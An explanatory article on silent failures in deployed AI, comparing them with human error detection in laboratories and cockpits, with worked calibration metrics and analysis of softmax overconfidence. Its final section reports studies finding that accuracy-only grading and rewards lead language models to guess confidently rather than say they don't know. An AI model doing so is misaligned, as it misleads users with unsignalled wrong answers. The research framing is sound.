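# Silent failure and self-monitoring in deployed AI systems, compared with human error detection

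## What does it mean for an AI system to fail silently?

A silent failure is a wrong output or failed action with no error message, warning or other sign that anything is wrong. A loud failure comes with such a sign, for example a crash, an error message or a refusal. Programmers have long preferred loud failures. *The Zen of Python* (Peters, 2004), a list of maxims for the Python programming language, includes "Errors should never pass silently."

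That maxim is hard to follow with systems that learn from data. A trained model almost always returns something, and a wrong answer usually has the same form as a right one. These systems are usually compared with people, because a person who makes a mistake often notices it, corrects it or asks for help. How often people do this, and whether engineers can build machines that do the same, are empirical questions.

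### A crash and an invented football match

On 18 November 2025, a faulty file spread through the network of Cloudflare, which carries and filters web traffic for its customers' sites. The file listed the traits that a machine-learning model uses to tell automated visitors from human ones, and it had grown past a fixed limit of 200 entries. The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic-routing software crashed when it read the file, and visitors got error pages. Cloudflare (2025) reports that errors first appeared on customer traffic at 11:28, an automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and a manual investigation began at 11:32. From the errors, engineers knew within minutes that something had broken, but not what. They at first suspected an attack, and core traffic did not flow normally again until 14:30.

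On 24 October 2025, West Midlands Police in England gave a local safety group a written report about supporters of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. It said the club's most recent UK match was against West Ham United, in a European competition, on 9 November 2023. No such match took place, but nothing in the statement's wording gave a reader cause to check it. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, reports that an interviewee traced the statement to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it a hallucination, meaning a fluent statement that a language model has made up. The group had already advised against admitting the away fans on 16 October, after an oral briefing that did not include the invented match. But Cooke adds that the inaccuracies would have been in the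 police commanders' minds when they recommended this. The group's chair meant to rely on the written report when reconsidering the question. On 6 January 2026, the chief constable told a parliamentary committee that the force had used no AI tools for the report. In a later letter to MPs, he acknowledged the error's origin, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*.

In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) distinguish loud failures from silent ones by whether ordinary monitoring can detect them. They studied gateways, the software that passes requests from applications to language models run by several companies. Loud failures are crashes, timeouts and error codes, while silent failures return the status code 200, which means success, with the wrong content. In one bug they found, two processes serving the same conversation each read its history, added a turn and wrote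 the result back, so the later write erased the earlier one. The model then answered from an incomplete history while every request returned 200. Pandey and Singh noticed only because a separate benchmark of conversational consistency showed drops they could not explain.

They argue that silent failures persist because they don't trigger the alerts that lead engineers to fix loud ones. Their catalogue contains five failures, too few to establish a general rule. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) covers more cases, using AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. The agents treated an explicit tool error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible wrong value as a problem in 58.8%.

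Researchers do not use the term "silent failure" consistently. In the older engineering literature, Avizienis et al., in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call a failure "signaled" if the system warns of it and "unsignaled" if it does not. They reserve "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all, which is nearly the opposite of the sense used here. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) instead sorts failures by the user's reaction: a failure is visible if the user noticed it and responded, and invisible otherwise. This differs from classifying failures by the system's output, because a user who already knows the answer can notice a failure that came with no warning, while one who ignores warnings can miss a failure that the system signaled.

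### Four steps inside self-monitoring

Self-monitoring means that a system checks its own inputs, outputs or actions for signs of error. The term covers four distinct steps: registering an error, signalling it, correcting it, and having someone act on the signal. A system registers an error if something inside it is different when it is wrong. It signals the error if that difference reaches a person or another program in a form they can use. Each step can succeed while the next one fails.

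Avizienis and colleagues do not separate registering an error from signalling it, since they count an error as detected only when a message or signal indicates its presence. The distinction matters little for conventional software, but researchers now measure a version of it in language models. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares the confidence that researchers can read from a model's internal activity with the confidence the model states in its answer. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) adds how confident the model seems to readers. A model could hold usable information about its own errors and still produce text that leaves it out, or convey it in words that readers misunderstand.

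*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes how Wu's personal assistant, a system built from language models and scheduled jobs, recorded an error and then lost it. A logging bug saved an error page into a store of source material. A language model later mistook the text for news and wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face, which the system sent to the user as a routine digest. In another incident, a component dropped into an unfiltered mode for five days, and nobody read the log line it wrote about the change. Wu estimates that a person reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures. The study covers 22 incidents in one system, and Wu included only those in which every automated indicator had stayed green, so the figure is weak evidence of how often automated checks work in general.

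Attempts to correct an error can also make it worse. When a model provider returned a brief error during Pandey and Singh's tests, all 100 of their agents detected it and retried after the same fixed interval. The simultaneous retries used up the provider's request limit every time, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently.

In the Cloudflare outage, the last step failed. The company's older routing software read the same faulty file and did not crash. It gave all traffic a bot score of zero, and customers with rules to block bots turned away large numbers of legitimate visitors. Scores ordinarily run from 1, for certainly automated, to 99, and Cloudflare associates scores below 30 with bots. Cloudflare documents zero as meaning that the software did not evaluate the request, so the output did show a problem to anyone who knew the code. But a rule that blocks every score below 30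 also blocks zero, and so treats unevaluated requests as bots.

### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Most attempts to make AI failures less silent start from a confidence score, a number the system gives for how likely an output is to be right. The score may come from the probabilities a network computes over its possible outputs, or from a percentage a language model writes when a user asks for one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, caution that the two are not interchangeable, because a model can have good probabilities and poor stated percentages, or the reverse.

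Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a program that reads eye scans. If the program is calibrated, eight in ten of the images to which it assigns an 80% chance of retinal disease do show disease. Discrimination is how well a score separates right outputs from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. A score can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

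The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence. In each bin $B_m$ they compare the share of right answers, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, with the average confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$, and then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

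The Brier score needs no bins. With $p_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, it is the mean squared gap between the two:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better on both. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* explains with a bet, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of right answers that score above it against the share of wrong answers that do. Scores with no information trace the diagonal, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) explains, and so have an AUROC of 0.5. Scores that perfectly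 separate right answers from wrong ones have an AUROC of 1.

### A worked example with 100 answers

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A assigns 80% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 95% to its right answers and 90% to its wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 80 right answers | 80% | 95% |
| Confidence on the 20 wrong answers | 80% | 90% |
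| Expected calibration error, one bin | 0 | 0.14 |
| Expected calibration error, two bins | 0 | 0.22 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A gives each of its 100 answers 80% confidence, and 80 of them are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.160. Its AUROC compares the confidence of each right answer with that of each wrong one. All 1,600 pairs are ties, and a tie counts as half a win, so the AUROC is 0.5. The confidence values don't help locate the 20 errors, so someone who wants to find them has to check all 100 answers. *CALIBER* (2026) warns more generally that a confidence estimate can be well calibrated on average and still fail to tell successes from failures.

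Model B is overconfident, with an average confidence of 94% against an accuracy of 80%. Its Brier score, 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.164, is slightly worse than Model A's. Yet the right answer has the higher confidence in all 1,600 pairs, so AUROC is 1. A threshold at 92% flags every wrong answer and no right ones.

Model B's calibration error depends on how its answers are grouped into bins. With all 100 answers in one bin, the error is |0.80 − 0.94| = 0.14. With a separate bin for each of the two confidence values, it is 0.8 × |1 − 0.95| + 0.2 × |0 − 0.90| = 0.04 + 0.18 = 0.22. The single bin gives a lower figure because Model B's underconfidence about its right answers offsets some of its overconfidence about the wrong ones. With the common choice of ten equal-width bins, 0.90 falls exactly on the edge between two bins, and the error is 0.22 if it is assigned to the lower bin and 0.14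 if it is assigned to the upper. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) reports a variant with equal numbers of answers in each bin as a check on this sensitivity. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

Two models so different in use can have nearly the same Brier score because the score combines calibration, resolution (how far accuracy differs between confidence levels) and the uncertainty built into the task. *EpiCaR* (2026) cites this decomposition as a merit of the measure. Both models face the same task uncertainty, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.160. Model A's calibration penalty and resolution are both zero, so its score is 0.160. Model B's calibration penalty adds 0.164 and its resolution subtracts 0.160, so its score is 0.164. Model B's fault is easier to repair. Anyone with a set of checked answers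 could relabel its 95% as 100% and its 90% as 0%, which would reduce its Brier score on those answers to zero. Relabelling can't help Model A in this way because it gives every answer the same confidence.

Real models can resemble Model B. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) wrote in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that classifiers "often fail silently" by being confident and wrong. Their network for reading handwritten digits had an average confidence of 86% on the digits it got wrong, which would reassure most readers. Its confidence still separated correct answers from errors well, with an AUROC of 97%, because it was nearly always higher on the digits the network got right.

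### When the data change

All of these figures describe a model's performance on a particular set of questions. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco that then has to drive through snow for the first time in a Boston winter. The car is more likely to fail, and its confidence may not drop accordingly. They stress that a model that is well calibrated in the laboratory is not guaranteed to stay so on data that differ meaningfully from its training data.

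On harder questions, Model A might get only 60 of 100 right while still assigning 80% confidence to every answer. Its calibration error would then rise from 0 to 0.20, even though the model hadn't changed. Model B's 92% threshold is no safer, because the model could answer new questions wrongly with 95% confidence.

### Which property a use requires

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense judge AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration because it measures only how scores rank answers, not whether the scores match actual accuracy. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC instead, because the percentages that models output are often on the wrong scale but may still rank answers usefully. Which measure is better depends mostly on what the score is used for.

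A person who bases a decision on a single percentage needs that percentage to be calibrated. In Rudner and Toner's example, a doctor would treat a patient with a 0.1% chance of retinal disease differently from one with a 30% chance, though a classifier would label neither scan as diseased. Model B's 90% would badly mislead such a reader, because every answer it gives with 90% confidence is wrong. People who read language models' percentages can rarely check them against published calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families and found no such results.

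A queue for human review needs discrimination because it must put the most likely errors in front of a reviewer first. Model B is ideal for this, while Model A is worthless. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's motivating case also requires discrimination. They imagine two models that are each right 90% of the time and prefer the calibrated one because it flags its errors, but Model A meets their definition of calibration without flagging anything.

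AUROC doesn't depend on how rare errors are, so it can't be used alone to predict how much work the review queue will create. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit reader got only 1.69% of its test images wrong. It detected those errors with an AUROC of 97%, but its precision, averaged over the possible thresholds, was about 48%, so roughly half the images it sent to a reviewer would already have been classified correctly. The choice of threshold therefore depends on how much harm a missed error would do and how many cases the reviewers can check.

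## How often do people notice and correct their own errors?

People miss a large share of their own errors. The share depends on the kind of error, what happens after it, and who else is watching.

### How a person finds an error

To notice an error, a person has to compare what happened with something else, such as the action they intended or the result they expected. In a 1990 diary study, Sellen asked 75 people to report the errors they made during the day and how they found them. Alexander's 1998 thesis on pilots' errors, *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, summarises the results. People found 39.5% of the errors through an unexpected outcome, 11.2% by perceiving the wrong action itself, and 7.6% because something blocked them from carrying on, as when a flight computer rejects an entry. Another person pointed out 15.6%. The rest were forgotten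 actions, which people recalled through a reminder or by going back over what they had done. A diary can only contain errors that somebody found, so it can't show how many errors went unnoticed.

To measure how often people notice their own errors, someone else has to know the right answers. In a 1984 experiment that Alexander describes, Allwood had 16 people think aloud while solving two statistics problems. They detected 69% of their errors, mostly because they suddenly spotted something wrong or grew suspicious of a strange result. Routine checks that weren't prompted by suspicion caught very few.

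Nurses did much worse in Barker's 1962 hospital study. An observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who noticed none of them, according to Alexander. More than a third were omitted doses. The procedure had no built-in check against the doctor's original orders, and staff could attribute a patient's poor response to the illness. Barker estimated that about 51,000 such errors occurred in a year, compared with 36 filed reports.

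### Slips, lapses and mistakes

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason distinguishes errors by where they arise. In a slip, the plan is right but the action is wrong. In a lapse, the person forgets to act. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong. Alexander gives examples from pilots' reports. One captain made a slip when he understood an instruction to descend to 8,000 feet but entered 3,000. Another had a lapse when he became distracted while climbing and forgot to level off at 10,000 feet. A third made a mistake while landing. He waited for automated height callouts before raising the nose, not realising that they don't occur if the aircraft descends too quickly, and landed very hard.

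Reason expected people to catch slips more easily than mistakes. The captain who entered 3,000 still had the right number in mind, so a glance at the display could have revealed the mismatch. The captain waiting for a callout was doing exactly what he had planned, so comparing his action with his intention would not have revealed the error. Reason expected people to catch lapses quickly too, but Alexander argues that they are hard to detect, because someone who has done nothing has no result to check.

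Allwood's results fit the prediction about slips. His participants caught 87% of their errors in carrying out a method but only 52% of their errors in choosing one. Rizzo and colleagues (1987) found a less consistent pattern among 16 people searching a database, who detected 1,097 of their 1,277 errors. In one condition, participants missed similar shares of their slips and lapses (16%) and their mistakes on unfamiliar problems (18%). In the other, they missed 5% of their slips and lapses and 32% of their mistakes on unfamiliar problems.

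Alexander looked for the same pattern in 245 reports that airline pilots had sent to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential US database. Slips made up only 20.1% of the errors, compared with 41.4% for lapses and 38.5% for mistakes. Alexander infers that pilots correct most slips before they cause anything worth reporting. That is plausible, but slips could also be rarer or less harmful than the other errors. The reports are also a selected sample, because pilots who file one gain some protection from penalties and so have most reason to report violations that an air traffic controller saw. In addition, Alexander had to leave out many reports with no explanation of how the error was detected.

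Within this sample, pilots were no better at catching their own slips than their lapses or mistakes. They detected 14% of their slips, 26% of their lapses and 19% of their mistakes, and the differences in who detected each type were not statistically significant. Controllers detected more than half of each type. This partly reflects which errors pilots report, but controllers also know what the instruction was, while a pilot who mishears it and correctly follows what they heard has no mismatch to notice.

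### Noticing errors in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of selected reports, because a computer records every wrong answer. Niessen, Wickert and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness*, showed 21 people two pictures at a time and asked them to choose one of four targets, such as a blue ball or a green ice cream. If one of the pictures matched a target in both object and colour, that target was the right answer. Otherwise, the right answer was the target whose object and colour were both missing from the pictures. Participants had a time limit and rated each of their answers as right or wrong. They answered wrongly in 18.3% of trials and detected 69.1% of those errors. In a second experiment, 20 new participants detected 68.4% of their errors.

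Participants noticed 87.1% of their errors when the rule was to look for the missing target, but only 48.7% when it was to look for a match. On the matching trials, they wrongly doubted fewer than 1% of their correct answers, and when they thought they had made an error, they were usually right. Niessen and colleagues describe the 48.7% as chance level, which understates how well participants detected errors.

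These ratings can be scored in the same way as a model's confidence. Participants doubted 69.1% of their wrong answers and 1.8% of their right ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.84. The average participant gave about 409 answers within the time limit, got 82 wrong, and failed to notice 27 of those errors. So about 20% of all answers were wrong, compared with about 8% of the answers participants believed were right.

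None of these results shows how often people notice their errors in everyday life. Niessen and colleagues designed their task to produce unnoticed errors, which are usually too rare in experiments to study easily. The rate also varies by task. In *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* (Kirschner, Humann and colleagues, 2020), 63 people made rapid judgements about numbers, with at most 1.2 seconds for each, and noticed 57.8% of their errors.

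*Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* (Dumsky, Maier and colleagues, 2025) reports a detection rate of 85%, but only for the 21 "good detectors" among its 33 participants. Participants had to identify the middle letter in a row and ignore the letters on either side, which always called for a different key from the middle one. In a third of the trials the middle letter was missing, so participants could not know the right answer, but they could know that they had wrongly responded to the outer letters. The good detectors recognised 81.6% of these errors. When they had pressed a key that did not match the outer letters, they could not tell whether they were right, and they answered "unsure" 93% of the time. People can therefore know that they are wrong without knowing the right answer, and some can also recognise when they have no basis for judging.

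### The error-related negativity

The brain responds to many errors with the error-related negativity, a brief dip in voltage at the front and centre of the scalp that peaks 50 to 100 milliseconds after a wrong response. Researchers still disagree about what produces it. One theory is conflict between competing responses, and another is a difference between the expected and actual result. A second signal, the error positivity, follows about 200 to 500 milliseconds after the error.

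Early experiments found that the error-related negativity was equally strong whether or not people noticed the error. According to *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, this led to a decade-long consensus that the brain registers errors the person is unaware of. If that consensus is right, people too can register an error without being able to signal it.

Later results are mixed. *Error awareness and the insula*, a review, cites experiments in which people were less likely to notice errors followed by a weaker error-related negativity. But Wang, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Error-related negativity and error awareness in a Go/No-go task*, found no significant difference in the negativity between noticed and unnoticed errors, although brain activity in the 4–8 Hz range was stronger after noticed ones. Kirschner and colleagues found a stronger negativity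 after noticed errors, but the difference just missed statistical significance in their main analysis and reached it only when they controlled for trial timing. The negativity is probably somewhat weaker after unnoticed errors in some tasks, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular person has noticed a particular error.

The negativity isn't necessary for noticing an error either. When the middle letter was absent in Dumsky and colleagues' experiment, the good detectors recognised their errors but showed no measurable negativity. Dumsky and colleagues argue that the negativity depends on knowing the right response, which participants could not know in those trials. The error positivity still appeared, and across studies it follows awareness more consistently. Even so, a classifier that Kirschner and colleagues trained on brain activity after errors predicted whether the person had noticed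 with only 63.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Noticing an error does not reliably improve later performance. Kirschner and colleagues' participants slowed down slightly after errors they had noticed, but not after errors they had missed. Niessen and colleagues' participants slowed down about equally after both kinds of error, and were a little less accurate after an error than after a correct answer.

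### Errors in the cockpit

Airline crews are highly trained, and one of the two pilots has the job of monitoring the other. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) describes an archive of data from ordinary flights, collected by observers who sat in the cockpit and promised the crews confidentiality. Observers recorded at least one error on about 80% of flights. Crews did not detect, or did not respond to, about 45% of the errors. About 6% of errors led to another error, and about 19% led to an "undesired aircraft state", such as a wrong altitude, that clearly reduced the margin of safety.

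Berman and Dismukes (2010) counted errors more strictly in *Designing a Better Error Trap*. Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 flights at three airlines and tried to record every deviation from written procedure, however minor. He recorded 899, and crews caught 18% of them.

| Type of deviation | Recorded | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Primary procedures, such as setting up systems or following a clearance | 314 | 35.4% |
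| Use of checklists | 194 | 14.4% |
| Monitoring, such as callouts and cross-checks | 391 | 5.6% |

These differences probably arose because some errors had more visible consequences than others. The full report, *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), gives the counts for particular deviations. Crews caught 14 of 18 errors in using the panel that controls the autopilot, but only one of 113 omitted verifications. A wrong autopilot setting can send the aircraft the wrong way, but an omitted verification usually has no visible effect because the item the pilot should have checked is nearly always set correctly. Pilots therefore get little feedback when their checking deteriorates.

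The pilot responsible caught 17% of the deviations that were corrected, or about 3% of all the deviations recorded. The other pilot caught 63% of those corrected, and people such as air traffic controllers caught 19%. The true rate of self-correction must be higher, since an observer can't record an error that a pilot corrects before it shows.

Detection also varied with rank. Captains caught 27.9% of the deviations that first officers made while flying, while first officers caught 12.1% of captains'. Dismukes and Berman could not tell whether first officers noticed less or were less willing to speak. Simulator experiments they cite suggest that willingness is part of the reason, since captains tended to correct errors with commands and first officers with hints. When pilots of either rank let an error pass, they most often explained that they had noticed it but thought it too minor to mention.

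### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The error-detection rates for laboratory volunteers (69%) and airline crews (18%) were measured differently, so they don't show that the volunteers are better at catching errors. The volunteers had to judge every answer, and the computer could identify the wrong ones. A cockpit observer can credit a crew with catching an error only if someone speaks or acts, so a pilot who notices a deviation but does neither looks the same as one who never noticed.

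The types of error also differ. Some of the cockpit deviations were deliberate, and a pilot who knowingly runs a checklist from memory has no error to discover. This could affect the figures a great deal, since intentional noncompliance made up 54% of the errors in an earlier set of airline observations by Klinect and colleagues (1999).

Estimates vary widely even among studies of pilots. Klinect and colleagues reported that crews caught 36% of errors, while Thomas and Petrilli (2006) found that crews in a flight simulator detected and managed 63%. Dismukes and Berman think their own figure is lower partly because they recorded very minor deviations and partly because a simulator does not fully reproduce the pressures of a real flight.

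Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews deviated on well under 1% of their opportunities, so a low catch rate does not mean that crews were careless. Those opportunities were numerous, since the checklists alone at one airline contained 197 items for pilots to call out or answer. In the 31 flights whose outcomes Dismukes and Berman analysed, 89% of deviations had no discernible effect beyond weakening a safeguard.

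### Feedback, doubt and other people

Much of people's advantage over AI systems in noticing their own errors comes from feedback, so the usual comparison overstates how well people notice errors unaided. For example, a person may miss an error until an aircraft turns the wrong way or a total looks absurd. The nurses in Barker's study got little such feedback, and their errors were about as silent as a model's.

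People also have a sense of doubt, which can prompt them to look for evidence. In Alexander's reports, pilots caught 12 of the 24 errors they made while working out an unfamiliar problem, but only 3 of the 29 they made by misapplying a familiar rule. This surprised Alexander, because earlier research suggested that errors on unfamiliar problems are the hardest to notice. Alexander's explanation is that pilots facing a new problem are unsure of themselves and check whether their solution worked, while pilots following a familiar rule are confident and do not. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people are less likely to notice an error when they feel confident.

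Institutions can require checks even when nobody feels any doubt. Routine checks revealed 31% of the errors that Alexander's pilots found in the cockpit, more than any other cue. Allwood's participants, who worked alone with no required procedure, found at most 5% of either main type of error this way. Airlines can also learn from errors that their crews missed. Continental Airlines used observations from 1996 to train its pilots. When observers returned in 2000, the airline's safety director reported 70% fewer approaches that failed to meet its criteria for a stable descent. There was no comparison group, so other changes at the airline may have contributed.

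These layers of protection can still fail together. On 14 August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus with its cabin pressurisation set to manual, apparently by maintenance staff. The pilots missed the setting in their preflight procedures and again in two checklists. As the aircraft climbed, a horn warned them that cabin pressure was too low. The same horn also warns that an aircraft is not correctly set up for take-off, and the pilots apparently mistook it for that warning. They lost consciousness from lack of oxygen, and the aircraft flew on by autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed, killing all 121 people on board.

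## Why does a model give no sign when it is wrong?

People mostly notice their errors by seeing the consequences or feeling doubt. A model often gets no information about consequences, and its confidence score, the nearest thing it has to doubt, can be high when it is wrong. Part of the problem is the design of common kinds of network, which cannot answer "none of these" and can become more confident on unfamiliar inputs. The rest comes mostly from how developers train, grade and deploy models, and developers can change those practices.

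### A classifier has no "none of these"

A standard classifier computes a raw score for each class in its training data. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. With $K$ classes and a score of $z_k$ for class $k$, the probability of that class is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier for cats, dogs and horses gives the three animals probabilities that add up to 100%. If it receives a picture of a lorry, it still has to divide the 100% among them, and it may give 99% to one.

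Here are four sets of scores such a classifier might produce. The last column is used in training and applies if the picture really is a cat.

| Raw scores (cat, dog, horse) | Probabilities | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 0.41 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% | 0.14 |
| 6, 3, 0 | 95.0%, 4.7%, 0.2% | 0.05 |
| −8, −9, −10 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 0.41 |

Tripling the scores raises the confidence in "cat" from 66.5% to 95.0%, although the picture and the ranking of the classes stay the same. Subtracting ten from every score leaves the confidence unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If uniformly low scores meant that a picture resembled none of the animals, softmax would discard that information.

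This limit comes with softmax, but developers don't have to rely on softmax alone. They can compute a separate score for how unfamiliar an input is, or add an "other" class, though it is hard to collect examples of everything else in the world.

Language models also use softmax to choose the next token (a word or piece of a word). But softmax does not prevent them from abstaining, because they can write "I don't know". Whether they write this depends on their training.

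### Larger scores reduce the training loss

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, which for most classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability they give the right class. In the table, tripling the scores on a picture of a cat cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.05, even though the classifier was already right. If the picture is a dog, the same tripling raises the loss from 1.41 to 3.05. Errors therefore limit confidence during training, but a large network eventually makes almost no errors on its training examples. After that, it can keep reducing its loss by enlarging the scores.

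Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, identified this as a likely cause of overconfidence. They compared image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of 100 kinds of object. An old five-layer design had a calibration error of 4.85%, while a more accurate 110-layer network had a calibration error of 16.53%. Late in the training of a similar deep network, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the loss on those images got worse because the network's probabilities were becoming less realistic. They also linked miscalibration to wider networks and to weaker penalties on large weights, but did not claim to have shown causation.

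The recommended repair, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one number before softmax. Dividing 4, 2, 0 by two, for example, gives back 2, 1, 0. Engineers choose the number using answers they have already checked. Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26% without changing any prediction. This kind of overconfidence is therefore easy to correct if the data in use resemble the checked examples.

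### Confidence can rise far from the training data

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides its possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the raw scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant. If someone multiplies an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there. The gaps between the scores then grow in proportion to the input, as they do in the first three rows of the table, and confidence approaches 100%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this happens for almost every starting input under a mild condition, which ordinary training nearly always meets.

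A rule that rejects low-confidence answers can't catch these inputs, because the model's confidence on them is high. Temperature scaling doesn't help either, since dividing the logits by a fixed number only delays the rise in confidence.

The theorem applies only if inputs can grow without limit, and pixel brightness has a maximum. But Hein and colleagues also found high confidence on ordinary images from outside the training classes. A classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle had an average confidence of 80% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on random noise. They then retrained it with added noise images, penalising confident answers on them. Average confidence fell to 26% on house numbers and 10% on noise, the lowest possible with ten classes, and accuracy on the original task did not get worse.

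The retraining didn't help with images that looked more like the training data. Average confidence on images of 100 other kinds of object stayed at 76%. Enlarging an input enough could still push the retrained network to 99.9% confidence. Hein and colleagues conclude that only a different architecture would remove the problem entirely, and prove that an older design, the radial basis function network, becomes maximally uncertain far from its training data. Overconfidence is therefore built into ReLU classifiers, but developers can reduce it through training or choose a different architecture.

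### Grading that rewards guessing

A language model's factual errors begin in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that some errors would occur even if that text contained no mistakes. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen.

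Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that models guess instead of saying they don't know because of how developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model's best answer has a 20% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns 0, so the model scores higher by guessing. If the benchmark instead deducts 3 points for a wrong answer, guessing averages 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points, and abstaining is better.

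More generally, let $p$ be the chance that an answer is right and $L$ the penalty for a wrong one. Answering beats abstaining if

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A grader who wants answers only above some confidence $t$ can set $t = L/(1+L)$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A confidence threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% requires 3 and 90% requires 9. Plain accuracy has no penalty, so its threshold is zero and any guess that might be right is worth making.

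*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |

Measured by accuracy alone, o4-mini does better than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost 1 point, o4-mini would score −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that only right answers counted, it answered nearly everything. The share of questions it got right rose by 5.8 percentage points, and the share it got wrong rose by 55.9. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it had given before, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions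 it would have got wrong.

Telling models the penalty for a wrong answer is not enough to make them abstain as often as they should. Kalai and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, telling each model how they would score its answers. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

Scoring models by accuracy alone can also discourage developers from adopting a remedy that works. In the same study, each model answered every question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised its score under a 1-point penalty from 0.43 to 0.52. Of ten influential benchmarks the researchers reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

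This does not prove that leaderboards caused the guessing, since developers can train a model on a different objective from the one they report. The evidence is more direct when developers use the same scoring as the training reward. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewarding right answers with 1 and everything else with 0 raised accuracy on factual questions but eliminated abstention. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that developers also use benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as training rewards, so the test's scoring rule can directly train a model to guess.

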